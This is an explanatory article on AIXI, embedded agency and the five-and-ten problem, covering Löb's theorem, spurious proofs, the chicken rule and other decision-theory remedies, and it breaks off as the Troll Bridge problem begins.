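# AIXI, embedded agents and the five-and-ten problem

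## AIXI and the difference between acting on a world and being part of it

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideally rational agent, introduced by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. The agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, learns about them by acting and observing, and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward over its lifetime. No computer can run AIXI, but it serves as a theoretical standard, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) still describes it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

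AIXI acts on its world from outside, whereas a robot or computer program is a physical part of the world it acts on. Other things in that world can copy, damage or predict it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys what changes for such an agent. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI, and the part of their survey most relevant here first appeared online as *Decision Theory* (2018). Their main illustration is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that can reason about its own code chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and may take the $5.

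### How AIXI chooses

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes an agent and its environment interacting in a loop. In each cycle, the agent sends out an action, such as a limb movement. The environment then returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Rewards can be rare. A chess-playing agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The loop ends at a fixed cycle, *m*.

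The agent does not know which environment it faces, so its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could simulate. Each program has a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments start out far more probable than complicated ones. The agent discards any program whose output disagrees with its observations, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. Random environments need no separate treatment, since they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

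Hutter's formula for the action in cycle *k* fits on one line, but it is easier to follow in two steps. Call the observation *o* and the reward *r* of a cycle, taken together, its percept *e*. The first step weighs a whole course of events:

$$W(e_1 \dots e_m \mid a_1 \dots a_m) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,e_1 \dots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

*U* is a universal machine, a general-purpose computer that can run any program, and ℓ(*q*) is the length of the program *q* in bits. The sum collects every program *q* that prints this particular series of percepts when *U* runs it with the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ as input, and it adds up their weights. The total measures how plausible that course of events is, given those actions. The second step uses these weights to choose the action:

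$$a_k^{*} = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_k + \dots + r_m)\, W(e_1 \dots e_m \mid a_1 \dots a_m)$$

The bracket before *W* contains the rewards from the present cycle through the last. To its left, sums and maxima alternate. The sums average over what the environment might return, and the maxima pick the best action at each stage. They alternate because the agent will see the result of one action before it chooses the next. The outermost "arg max" gives the action with the highest score, whereas "max" would give the score itself.

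*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI more compactly. It treats the weighted average of all candidate environments as a single environment, the mixture ξ, and defines AIXI as the optimal policy in ξ, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is ideal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all environments with these weights, though AIXI does not earn the most in every environment. AIXI also needs no separate instruction to explore, because the expected reward it maximizes already includes the later rewards an experiment is likely to bring.

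### Why AIXI can evaluate an action it will not take

In the formula, the actions appear in *U*(*q*, *a*₁ … *a*ₘ) as an input to the candidate environment. To work out what a different action would lead to, AIXI runs the same programs on a different input. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write the probability of percepts *e* under an environment ν as ν(*e* ‖ *a*). The double bar marks the actions as supplied from outside the environment model, which assigns them no probability. As Wyeth (2025) puts it in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, AIXI plans its decisions rather than predicting them.

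A small case shows what this buys. Suppose that AIXI must take one of two bills, $5 or $10, and that only two hypotheses have survived. Under hypothesis 1, with weight 0.75, the agent receives the face value of the bill it takes. Under hypothesis 2, with weight 0.25, it receives $1 whatever it takes. (Weights in this ratio can arise from program lengths: two programs of 10 and 11 bits for hypothesis 1, and one of 11 bits for hypothesis 2, stand at three to one.) The values are then:

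| Action | Hypothesis 1 (0.75) | Hypothesis 2 (0.25) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take $5 | $5 | $1 | 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4.00 |
| Take $10 | $10 | $1 | 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.75 |

AIXI takes the $10. The value of 4.00 for the $5 bill is still valid even though AIXI never takes that bill, and it would be the same if an onlooker knew the choice in advance. With two rounds, the calculation alternates between sums and maxima. Taking either bill in the first round reveals which hypothesis is true, so the second round is worth $10 with probability 0.75 and $1 with probability 0.25, which is 7.75 again. Taking the $5 first is therefore worth 11.75 over both rounds, and taking the $10 first is worth 15.50.

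*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) describes a limitation of this independence. In AIXI's framework, the expected reward for an action does not depend on how confident the agent is that it will take that action. An environment may react to AIXI's past actions, so a hypothesis can include an opponent who studies AIXI's record. But the hypothesis's output cannot depend on AIXI's policy or on AIXI's expectations about its own choice. Hoang constructs a case that breaks this rule. A predictor knows the probability an agent assigns to opening each of two boxes, and puts the prize in a box to which the agent assigns a probability of one half or less. The agent knows all this, so it must expect to choose the wrong box with a probability of at least one half. No environment in AIXI's collection works this way, so AIXI's answers to "what if I did the other thing?"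 are always well defined, but they can be wrong if the real world contains such a predictor.

### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant present the contrast through two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game, and AIXI is the mathematical version of him. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is outside the game and nothing in it can change how he thinks.

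Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Which action she takes is one more fact about that world, and she takes only one, so it is unclear what it would mean for that action to be better than the rest. Demski and Garrabrant list four marks of an agent in her position:

- It has no well-defined input and output channels.
- It is smaller than its environment, and so cannot store a complete model of it.
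- It can reason about itself and improve itself.
- It consists of parts similar to those of the environment.

The four are connected. For instance, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of the agent, which makes it unclear where the agent's output ends. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic", and Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. A dualistic agent is modelled as separate from its environment and joined to it only by fixed channels. An embedded agent is part of the environment it reasons about and is smaller than that environment.

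The dualistic model is often harmless. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that it is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, since nothing on the board contains information about the program except its moves. The model fails for a machine that has to check and repair itself, and for one that meets other machines with the same source code.

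### The missing function

Most theories of rational choice reduce to the instruction "arg max *f*(*a*)", which means scoring each action *a* with a function *f* and taking the action with the highest score. AIXI has such a function because each of its hypotheses turns actions into percepts. Emmy, in Demski and Garrabrant's words, "doesn't have a function. She just has an environment". The core of the objection is that an agent inside the world does not start with the function from actions to outcomes that "arg max" needs, so a theory that takes the function for granted has skipped the hard part of the problem.

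Everitt and colleagues formalise the gap. In the dualistic setting, each action *a* comes with a probability distribution over outcomes. In the embedded setting, the agent has a joint distribution over a hidden state *s*, its own action *a* and the outcome *e*, where the hidden state may influence both the action and the outcome. This distribution does not determine which function of the action the agent should maximise, even though it covers everything that might happen, including the agent's choice. The same difficulty arises in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025). The agent in that theory has a model that generates both actions and percepts, and it must extract a map from actions to percepts before it can choose.

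Two ways of extracting one dominate the literature. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what one should expect on learning that one had done it. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would cause. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues:

$$\text{evidential:}\quad P(e \mid a) = \sum_s P(e \mid s, a)\,P(s \mid a)$$

$$\text{causal:}\quad P(e \mid do(a)) = \sum_s P(e \mid s, a)\,P(s)$$

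Only the last factor differs, because the evidential rule treats the act as evidence about the hidden state and the causal rule does not. The two rules give different recommendations in Newcomblike problems, where the outcome depends on a prediction or copy of the agent as well as on its act. In the original Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds a thousand dollars and an opaque box holds either a million or nothing. A reliable predictor has put in the million only if it expected the agent to leave the transparent box alone. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, since doing so is good evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since the contents are already fixed and the transparent box adds a thousand either way. With these sums, the evidential rule favours taking one box as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05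 per cent of the time.

The evidential rule has another weakness, which matters in the five-and-ten problem. The conditional probability of *e* given *a* is *P*(*e* and *a*) divided by *P*(*a*). If the agent is certain that it will not do *a*, this is 0/0, which is undefined. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every action a nonzero probability, and Meulemans and colleagues impose a similar condition, which they call a "grain of uncertainty". Both conditions ensure that the conditional probability is defined, but its value may still not be sensible.

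### A different complaint from "nobody can run it"

Demski and Garrabrant say outright that their point is not the older criticism that AIXI is impractical. They compare themselves to a theorist who studies an abstract model to understand something, and who is unmoved when a programmer protests that the model would never finish running. AIXI is indeed uncomputable. Hutter calls its actions "limit-computable", which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, though nothing indicates when it has settled.

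AIXI's uncomputability and its dualism are separate problems. Hutter reports that a computable approximation of AIXI learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being told the rules. That program is still as dualistic as the original. Wyeth argues that some problems of embedded agents, such as an environment that corrupts the agent's source code, have little to do with limits on computing power.

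AIXI considers only computable hypotheses, but AIXI itself is incomputable, so none of its hypotheses can contain it. In 2012 Hutter left open whether AIXI is self-aware in the technical sense of having and using a model of its own algorithm. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, now state that AIXI cannot consider itself as embedded in its environment. Later versions of AIXI that model themselves fix the mismatch between the agent and its hypotheses, but their designers still have to decide how the agent should use a model of everything to score each action.

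### Some logic for agents that prove things

In the best-known form of the five-and-ten problem, the agent relies on proofs, whereas AIXI relies on probabilities. The agent uses Peano arithmetic (PA), which *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* introduces as the standard axiomatization of arithmetic. PA is formally about whole numbers, but numbers can encode programs and their execution steps, so PA can also express claims such as "program *A* outputs 5". If a program halts with some output, PA can prove that it does.

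Proofs have numerical codes too, so PA can express claims about its own proofs. The sign □ stands for "is provable", so □*P* means that PA proves *P*. A sentence is true if it holds under the ordinary meaning of the arithmetical symbols, and some true sentences have no proof, as an essay in Inference explains. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Logicians generally take PA to be sound, but PA cannot establish this about itself. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it cannot even prove that it is free of contradiction, unless it contains one. So for some sentences *P*, PA does not prove "if □*P*, then *P*". Löb's theorem, which the five-and-ten argument depends on, identifies the sentences for which it does.

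An agent also needs some way to refer to itself. A program can contain its own source code by a trick called quining. One part of the program is a template, and the other part is an instruction to fill the template with a quotation of the template, which reproduces the whole program. Gödel's construction does the same for sentences. For any property that PA can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to Löb's theorem, says the institute is interested in logic because such self-reference arises when an algorithm "considers its own output as part of the universe".

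The last difficulty is with the word "if". In formal logic, "if *P* then *Q*" is a material conditional, which counts as true whenever *P* is false. This is harmless in mathematics but causes problems when an agent is choosing between actions. An action counterfactual states what would happen if the agent took a given action, including one it will not take. When the agent is a deterministic program with fixed inputs, its output is mathematically determined, so the action counterfactual for any other output is a counterlogical, a counterfactual whose "if" clause is logically impossible. Suppose the program outputs 5. Then "if it outputs 10, it receives $10" and "if it outputs 10, it receives nothing" are both true as material conditionals.

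## The five-and-ten problem: how an agent that knows its own code can choose the smaller sum

In the five-and-ten problem, choosing between $5 and $10 is easy because the agent cares only about how much money it gets. AIXI would take the $10 because it treats its action as an input it can vary freely. An embedded agent that knows its own source code may be able to work out in advance which bill it will take, and this knowledge makes the two bills hard to compare.

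Suppose first that the agent reasons with probabilities and follows the evidential rule. If it is certain that it will take the $5, the expected value of taking the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined, so the agent can't compare the two options. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such certainty is hard to avoid in standard Bayesian reasoning, because a probability distribution gives every logical truth a probability of 1. The output of a deterministic program is a logical truth, so a Bayesian agent that knows its code also knows its action. A realistic agent cannot deduce everything that follows from its code, but it may still deduce its own action.

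Division by zero at least produces an error. An agent that relies on proofs can assign the $10 bill a definite but badly wrong value, even though every step of its reasoning is valid.

### The two programs and Löb's theorem

Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent and its universe as two short programs:

```
A():
    search for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form
      "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)",  with x, y in {0, 5, 10}
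    if a proof turns up with x > y:   return 5
    otherwise:                        return 10

U():
    if A() = 10:   return 10
    if A() = 5:    return 5
```

The agent and the universe are programs that refer to each other by quining. The universe pays out the face value of the bill the agent takes. The agent takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 is worth more. Surprisingly, if the agent searches long enough, it finds such a proof and returns 5.

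The reason is Löb's theorem. If PA proves "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then PA proves *P*:

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

When *P* is "0 = 1", the sentence "if PA proves *P*, then *P*" is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this claim only if it also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem again.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referring sentence ψ, which PA proves equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then *P*". A proof of ψ would yield a proof of "if □ψ, then *P*" and, since PA can check proofs, a proof of □ψ. Together these give a proof of *P*, so □ψ implies □*P*. Now suppose PA proves "if □*P*, then *P*". Then it also proves "if □ψ, then *P*". This is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ, and from ψ it proves *P*.

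### The derivation

Let *A* and *U* be the outputs of the two programs, and let *P* be the sentence "(*A* = 5 → *U* = 5) and (*A* = 10 → *U* = 0)".

1. Suppose that PA proves *P*.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof of *P*, or of another sentence in which *x* is greater than *y*.
3. In either case the agent returns 5, so *A* = 5.
4. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
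5. "*A* = 10" is false, so the second half of *P* is true as a material conditional.
6. Therefore, if *P* is provable, *P* is true.
7. Steps 1 to 6 use only the source code of the two programs, so PA can carry them out. PA proves "if □*P*, then *P*".
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *P*.
9. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The sentence PA has proved is true. The agent does take the $5, so any statement of the form "if *A* = 10, then ..." is vacuously true. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it can prove that taking it would bring nothing, and it can prove this only because it rejects the $10. Further reasoning does not correct the error. The agent can also easily prove the sensible sentence, with *x* = 5 and *y* = 10, but its program ignores that proof and goes on searching.

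Step 2 assumes that the search is long enough. Löb's theorem covers proofs of any length, but a program that must act has to stop searching at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for limited searches. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement with a parameter *k*. Suppose the proof system shows, for every *k*, that *p*(*k*) is true if it has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) symbols, where *f* grows fast enough. Then the system proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. In the five-and-ten problem, *k* would be the limit on the agent's search. An agent with a very small limit finds no proof and takes the $10 by default, so it does worse with a longer search.

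The same mechanism can also produce good results. Critch considers a program that cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma if it can find a proof of at most *k* symbols that its opponent will cooperate. For large *k*, two copies of this program both cooperate, even though it seems that neither could finish its proof until the other had. Critch reports posing this case without hints to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom got it wrong at first.

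### Defaults, search order and short proofs

The agent returns 5 if it finds a certain kind of proof and 10 otherwise, and Demski and Garrabrant admit that treating the two bills differently is a slight cheat. In the comments on *Decision Theory*, Eigil Rischel asked why a mirror-image argument does not show that the agent takes the $10. The mirror-image sentence is "(*A* = 5 → *U* = 0) and (*A* = 10 → *U* = 10)". Even if PA proved it, the agent would return 10 only if its search found no proof favouring the $5. PA cannot rule out such a proof without assuming its own consistency, so the argument fails at step 3. Demski agrees that if the programmer swapped the roles of the two bills, the same reasoning would lead the agent to take the $10.

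A fairer design would search for any proof that gives a value to each action, and then take the better action. Its choice then depends on which proof it finds first. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) sets out the derivation for such an agent and marks the steps where the agent must know something about its own search order to get from "a proof exists" to "the agent will find that proof". For instance, it must know that if a proof of "*A* = 10 → *U* = 0" exists, it comes before any proof that gives the $10 a different value. These steps cannot always be available, because the agent could then use the same reasoning to prove that it takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

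A programmer could build in a harmful search order by accident. Demski observes that people who write theorem provers usually think of proofs as a fixed set to search through. They have no reason to ask how the search order affects which theorems are true.

The natural remedy is to look at short proofs first. This works in the simple universe, because the agent can read the value of each bill straight from the code of *U*. It fails when the universe is harder to predict, for example when *U* runs a long and complicated calculation before paying out the $10. A genuine proof of the payoff has to follow that calculation to its end. A spurious proof can skip it, because it shows that the agent never takes the $10. As the calculation gets longer, the genuine proof grows while the spurious one stays about the same length, so eventually the agent finds the spurious proof first.

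### How the problem came to light

Vladimir Slepnev described an early agent of this kind in 2010, in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*. The agent was a formal model of updateless decision theory (UDT), Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should choose the policy with the best expected result, given that its algorithm follows that policy. Slepnev's agent searches for theorems of the form "if the agent returns *a*, the world returns *u*", up to a length limit, and takes the action with the largest *u* it has found. This rule gives some protection, because if the agent could prove that it would not take an action, it could also prove that the action brings a million dollars, or any other sum, and would then take that action.

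Benja Fallenstein was the first to warn that spurious proofs threaten UDT, and others asked for a formal example. Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), gave one that March in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. A separate program, *Q*, searches for a proof and passes it to the agent, which checks whether the proof is valid and shows some action to be best. Action 1 brings 5 and any other action brings 10. *Q* searches only for a proof that action 1 brings 5 and that any other action brings at most 5. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so the agent verifies it and takes action 1.

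Vladimir Nesov commented that *Q* differs from an ordinary proof search only in ignoring the natural proofs, and that this is enough to make the conclusions of the spurious ones true. Slepnev concluded that guaranteeing valid arguments is not enough, since valid arguments can lead the agent to any action. Slepnev also noticed that a long calculation affects the length of proofs, and that if the calculation ends in a payment of 0, the agent may choose correctly because of a spurious proof.

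Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (2013), traces the problem to comparing actions. An agent that settles for any result of at least $7 only has to prove that the action it takes will bring that much. Because it then takes that action, the "if" clause is true and the conclusion cannot be vacuous. An agent that wants the most money must also evaluate actions it will not take, and for those the "if" clause is false. Finding the best action is rarely feasible, but Fallenstein shows that the problem also affects more realistic agents called "meliorizers", which keep to a fallback action unless they can prove that another action is better. The program in *Embedded Agency* fits this description, with taking the $10 as its fallback.

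One commenter objected that the program does not fail at anything, since nobody wrote it to maximise money. Demski replied that the aim of a design is to do well, and that someone unfamiliar with spurious proofs might write such an agent by accident. Demski also said that something like it was once a serious proposal.

### Uncertainty about one's own action

The derivation assumes that the agent knows exactly which program it is, but hardware can fail, so no physical agent should be completely certain of what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant answer that a little uncertainty often leaves the argument intact. An agent may be 95 per cent sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem as described, and the spurious proof can still hold if it does. Suppose the agent values the $10 bill at nothing if the description is right and at the full $10 if it is wrong. The expected value of the $10 bill is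 then 0.05 × $10 = $0.50, while that of the $5 bill is at least 0.95 × $5 = $4.75, so the agent still takes the $5.

Uncertainty removes the division by zero, but the value that replaces 0/0 can be absurd. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) includes an example by Nate Soares in which an agent can take $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of striking the agent's brain and making it do the opposite of what it normally would, in which case it must also pay $1,000 for a hospital visit. The agent knows that it takes the $100 if and only if a ray has struck it. An evidential agent reasons that taking the $100 would mean a net loss of $900, so it takes the $1. The rarity of cosmic rays makes no difference, because the agent calculates the payoff given that it took the $100.

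The agent takes the $100 only when a ray strikes, so its belief is accurate and its experience will never contradict it. A causal agent would take the $100, because its choice does not cause cosmic rays, and the supposed fact about its behaviour would turn out to be false. Soares infers that whether such a story is consistent depends on the algorithm the agent runs. The example assumes the harmful belief without explaining how an agent would acquire it, so it is not evidence that the failure is common. It does show that an agent can choose badly even when every action has a nonzero probability. Exploration, in which the agent actually takes each action occasionally, is a separate proposal for learning agents.

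People are also nearly certain which bill they would take, yet they take the $10 without trouble. Demski suggests that their predictions about the other bill may be no better than the agent's. Someone imagining taking the $5 might conclude "I would have to be blind". This absurd prediction does no harm because it concerns the worse option. The formal agent makes the same kind of prediction about the better option and cannot detect the mistake.

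### The wrong "if"

Step 5 of the derivation depends on the material conditional, which few people would accept as an account of "what would happen if". Chris Leong made this objection in *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, a comment on another writer's post about a formal model of such decisions. Leong argues that spurious counterfactuals arise only because the designers used the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual "if" so that they could keep working with proofs. Almost any other formal system would avoid the problem, so avoiding it is weak evidence that a system handles counterfactuals well.

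The post's author replied that evidential decision theory does not use the material conditional and can fail too, because of the division by zero. An agent using causal decision theory gets the right answer, but it does so by imagining physically impossible events. This could mislead it in a world where a demon destroys everything whenever the laws of physics are broken. Leong conceded that the problem was broader than it had seemed, but still held that it is hard only for systems with a particular weakness.

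Leong's diagnosis of the proof-based agent seems right, and Demski and Garrabrant probably wouldn't dispute it, since they present the example to show that a better "if" is needed. They lack an account of that "if" for an agent that can deduce its own action. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that a decision theory for embedded agents has to handle logically impossible suppositions.

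The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that the supposition has to be impossible. His *On Functional Decision Theory* reviews a theory that says an agent should ask what would follow if its decision algorithm, regarded as a mathematical function, gave a different output. If the function outputs *A*, the supposition that it outputs *B* is a counterlogical, meaning that it is logically impossible. Schwarz points out that mathematicians often reason from falsehoods, in proofs by contradiction, and accept whatever follows. By that standard everything follows, including the claim that one of the boxes in Newcomb's problem contains a round square. Schwarz would instead have the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses *B* in this problem". This claim is contingent, since there could be agents who choose *B*.

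The suggestion gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem, because an agent of the kind that takes the $10 receives $10. But the agent must set aside what it knows about its own code, and then decide what else to set aside. When a commenter on *Decision Theory* proposed a similar approach, reasoning about someone almost like oneself who chooses differently, Garrabrant answered, "Sure. How do you do that?" The details matter because the agent in the cosmic-ray example could suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes the $100 and still conclude that a ray must have struck it.

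### Putting a different action in the program's place

A more direct remedy is to ignore the agent's code. The agent could take the universe program, replace each call to *A*() with the number 5, and run it, then do the same with the number 10. The results are 5 and 10, so it takes the $10. Löb's theorem causes no trouble because the modified program no longer runs the agent's proof search. Benson-Tilsen notes that this kind of substitution gives correct values whenever the universe's output depends only on what the agent does. In reply to a commenter on *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, Slepnev admitted that searching for proofs adds "not much" to this method.

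What it does add is the ability to recognise copies. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the predictor runs a program called agent2, which is written differently from the agent but always gives the same output. The agent can substitute an action for its own call only, or for both calls:

| What the agent replaces | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Its own call, if agent2 takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
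| Its own call, if agent2 takes both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |
| Both calls | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that replaces only its own call finds that taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. The predictor's program reaches the same decision, so the opaque box is empty and the agent leaves with $1,000. Defenders of causal decision theory accept this result, since simple substitution is essentially their rule. An agent that can prove the two programs are equivalent replaces both calls, takes one box and receives the million. Benson-Tilsen keeps the proof-based design because it more closely models an agent that uses logic to recognise copies of itself.

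Adding randomness to the agent does not get around this difficulty. One commenter on Slepnev's 2012 post proposed giving the agent a small chance of changing its mind, which would block the spurious proofs. Slepnev replied that in Newcomb's problem it matters whether the agent and its copy share a source of randomness. If they do, whoever wrote the problem has in effect told the agent where its copy is. If they use separate sources, the agent still has to work out how the copy's choice relates to its own.

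Garrabrant describes a variant of the five-and-ten problem in which the agent has a twin with the same source code, and both receive nothing if they choose differently. Suppose the agent treats its twin's choice as a fixed fact and concludes that the twin takes the $5. The agent would then get nothing for taking the $10, so it takes the $5, and its twin does the same for the same reason. If each had treated the choice as shared, it would have compared $5 with $10. The misleading value is now part of the agent's model of its surroundings, so a safeguard that covers only its own action does not apply.

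Substitution works in the original problem because whoever wrote it put explicit calls to *A*() in the program *U*, marking where the agent's choice affects the world. Demski and Garrabrant argue that people find the correct counterfactuals obvious because they look at the problem from outside, where they can try out one agent after another. This requires them to have already divided the universe into an agent and a remainder with a hole for the agent, "which is most of the work". An agent inside the world has to find that hole itself, and there may be more than one, because it cannot observe how outcomes depend on its choice the way it can observe a bill on a table.

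## The chicken rule: doing whatever one has proved one will not do

The spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem depend on the agent being able to prove that it will not take the $10. Vladimir Nesov's chicken rule removes that ability by making the agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take. Slepnev published the rule in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). In a comment there, Nesov gives an earlier wording: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Researchers also call the rule "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers drive at each other and the first to swerve loses.

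### A three-step agent with an oracle

Slepnev gives the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle. This one reports whether a sentence has a proof in the agent's formal system, which here is PA. The agent therefore needs no limit on the length of its search. Slepnev disliked such limits because the programmer has to pick a number that nothing in the universe program determines. The agent has three steps:

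1. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action *a*, find a payoff *u* such that PA proves "if I take *a*, I get *u*". If some action has no such payoff, break down.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

Slepnev shows that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and the same argument works for the five-and-ten problem. PA proves "*A* = 5 → *U* = 5" and "*A* = 10 → *U* = 10" from the code of the universe alone. Suppose it also proved the spurious sentence "*A* = 10 → *U* = 0". Then taking the $10 would make *U* both 10 and 0, so PA would prove that the agent does not take the $10. By step 1, the agent would then take it, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, no such proof exists, and the agent finds the face value of each bill and takes the $10.

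Löb's theorem no longer causes trouble, because a spurious proof would now lead the agent to take the $10, making the proof's conclusion false. This argument relies on PA being sound, so the agent's own system cannot prove that spurious values are absent, as Slepnev confirmed to a commenter. The agent therefore cannot tell that step 1 will never apply, although someone studying it from outside can.

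The agent does not need anyone to mark where its choice enters the universe program. If PA can prove that a scrambled program is equivalent to the original, the agent does equally well in both. But the agent fails if it cannot prove a payoff for every action. Slepnev also had no good account of games between players with different programs or different payoffs.

The rule guarantees that PA stays consistent when one adds the assumption "the agent takes *a*", for any action *a*, so each action has a coherent imagined world. This made a commenter on the post hopeful about the rule, but the commenter then noticed that replacing the agent with an equivalent program that PA cannot analyse would give the same result. However, doing this by hand, like substituting an action for the agent's calls, requires first finding every place where the agent occurs in the universe.

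### Trying the best outcome first

Benson-Tilsen studied agents that have the oracle but no chicken step. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs in a fixed order that it knows and records the first payoff for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this payoff". It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. Benson-Tilsen assumes that there are finitely many actions, that the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes, and that PA can prove each action's true payoff.

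Under these assumptions, the agent records either an action's true payoff or the first payoff on its list. If it records a false payoff, PA proves two different payoffs for the same action, and therefore proves that the agent does not take it. Every sentence beginning "if I take this action" is then provable, so the search stops at the first payoff on the list.

In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the list for the $10 starts with 0 and the list for the $5 starts with 5. If PA proves that the agent does not take the $10, the agent records 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and so does not take the $10. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent does not take the $10, and the agent takes the $5. Now suppose both lists start with a value higher than any real payoff. If PA proved that the agent does not take the $10, the agent would record that high value for the $10, so the proof would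 no longer give the agent a reason to refuse it.

Benson-Tilsen proves that starting every list with the best conceivable payoff is the only order that guarantees the best choice. With any other order, another action's payoff may exceed the starting value of the action whose list starts lowest. The agent will then never take the lowest-starting action, however high its payoff would have been. Starting with the best payoff has the same effect as the chicken rule, because proving that one will not take an action makes it look as good as possible. The theorem covers only agents that search in this way, so it leaves open whether a different kind of agent could avoid playing chicken.

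It also explains why later agents have no explicit chicken step. Researchers define these agents in provability logic, a small formal language for reasoning about the sign □. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) describes the translation. One writes a program that asks the oracle about fairly simple sentences, which may mention the program's own output, and then finds a formula of provability logic that PA proves equivalent to a description of that output.

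The usual agent of this kind starts with the best outcome and checks whether PA proves that some action brings it about. If so, it takes that action, and if not, it moves on to the next-best outcome. As with Slepnev's agent of 2010, a proof that the agent will not take some action would make that action look best, and the agent would then take it, so the chicken rule is built into the search order. Because the agent acts on the first proof it finds, the proof cannot be vacuous. When the payoff provably depends only on the action, adding a finite set of true axioms to PA is enough for such an agent to do as well as any agent could.

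### What the rule costs

Benson-Tilsen is not satisfied with the chicken rule, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. The agent can never prove what it is about to do, however simple its code is, since any such proof would lead it to do something else.

The rule also prevents only the agent itself from proving in advance what it will choose. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number just before selecting it and at no other time, so that brain scans can show that it will select 5. Someone who has seen the scans knows the choice in advance but still needs an account of what would have happened if the agent had selected 10, which the chicken rule does not provide.

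An agent that could rewrite its own code might delete the chicken rule. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch proofs that certain updateless agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves. The proofs assume, among other things, that an agent's payoff depends on how it behaves and not on how it thinks. They do not settle whether an agent would keep the rule, because it might be indifferent to deleting it. The proofs also rely on expected payoffs for policies the agent will not follow. These payoffs are well defined only if the agent is not already certain of its policy, and the chicken rule is meant to prevent that certainty.

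Another problem arises when two otherwise identical agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma but check their actions in different orders. In step 1, one agent first checks whether PA rules out defecting, and the other first checks whether it rules out cooperating. PA cannot prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and each agent would take the first action it checked, so one would defect and the other would cooperate. PA therefore cannot prove that the two agents act alike. The search for payoffs in step 2 fails, and the first agent breaks down. Two agents that use the same order both cooperate.

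### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a decision problem that exploits the same gap in what PA can prove. *Troll Bridge* (Demski, 2019) presents Eisenstat's results as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic. The agent can also wade through the stream, which is worse than a safe crossing but better than an explosion. The universe program is:

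```
U():
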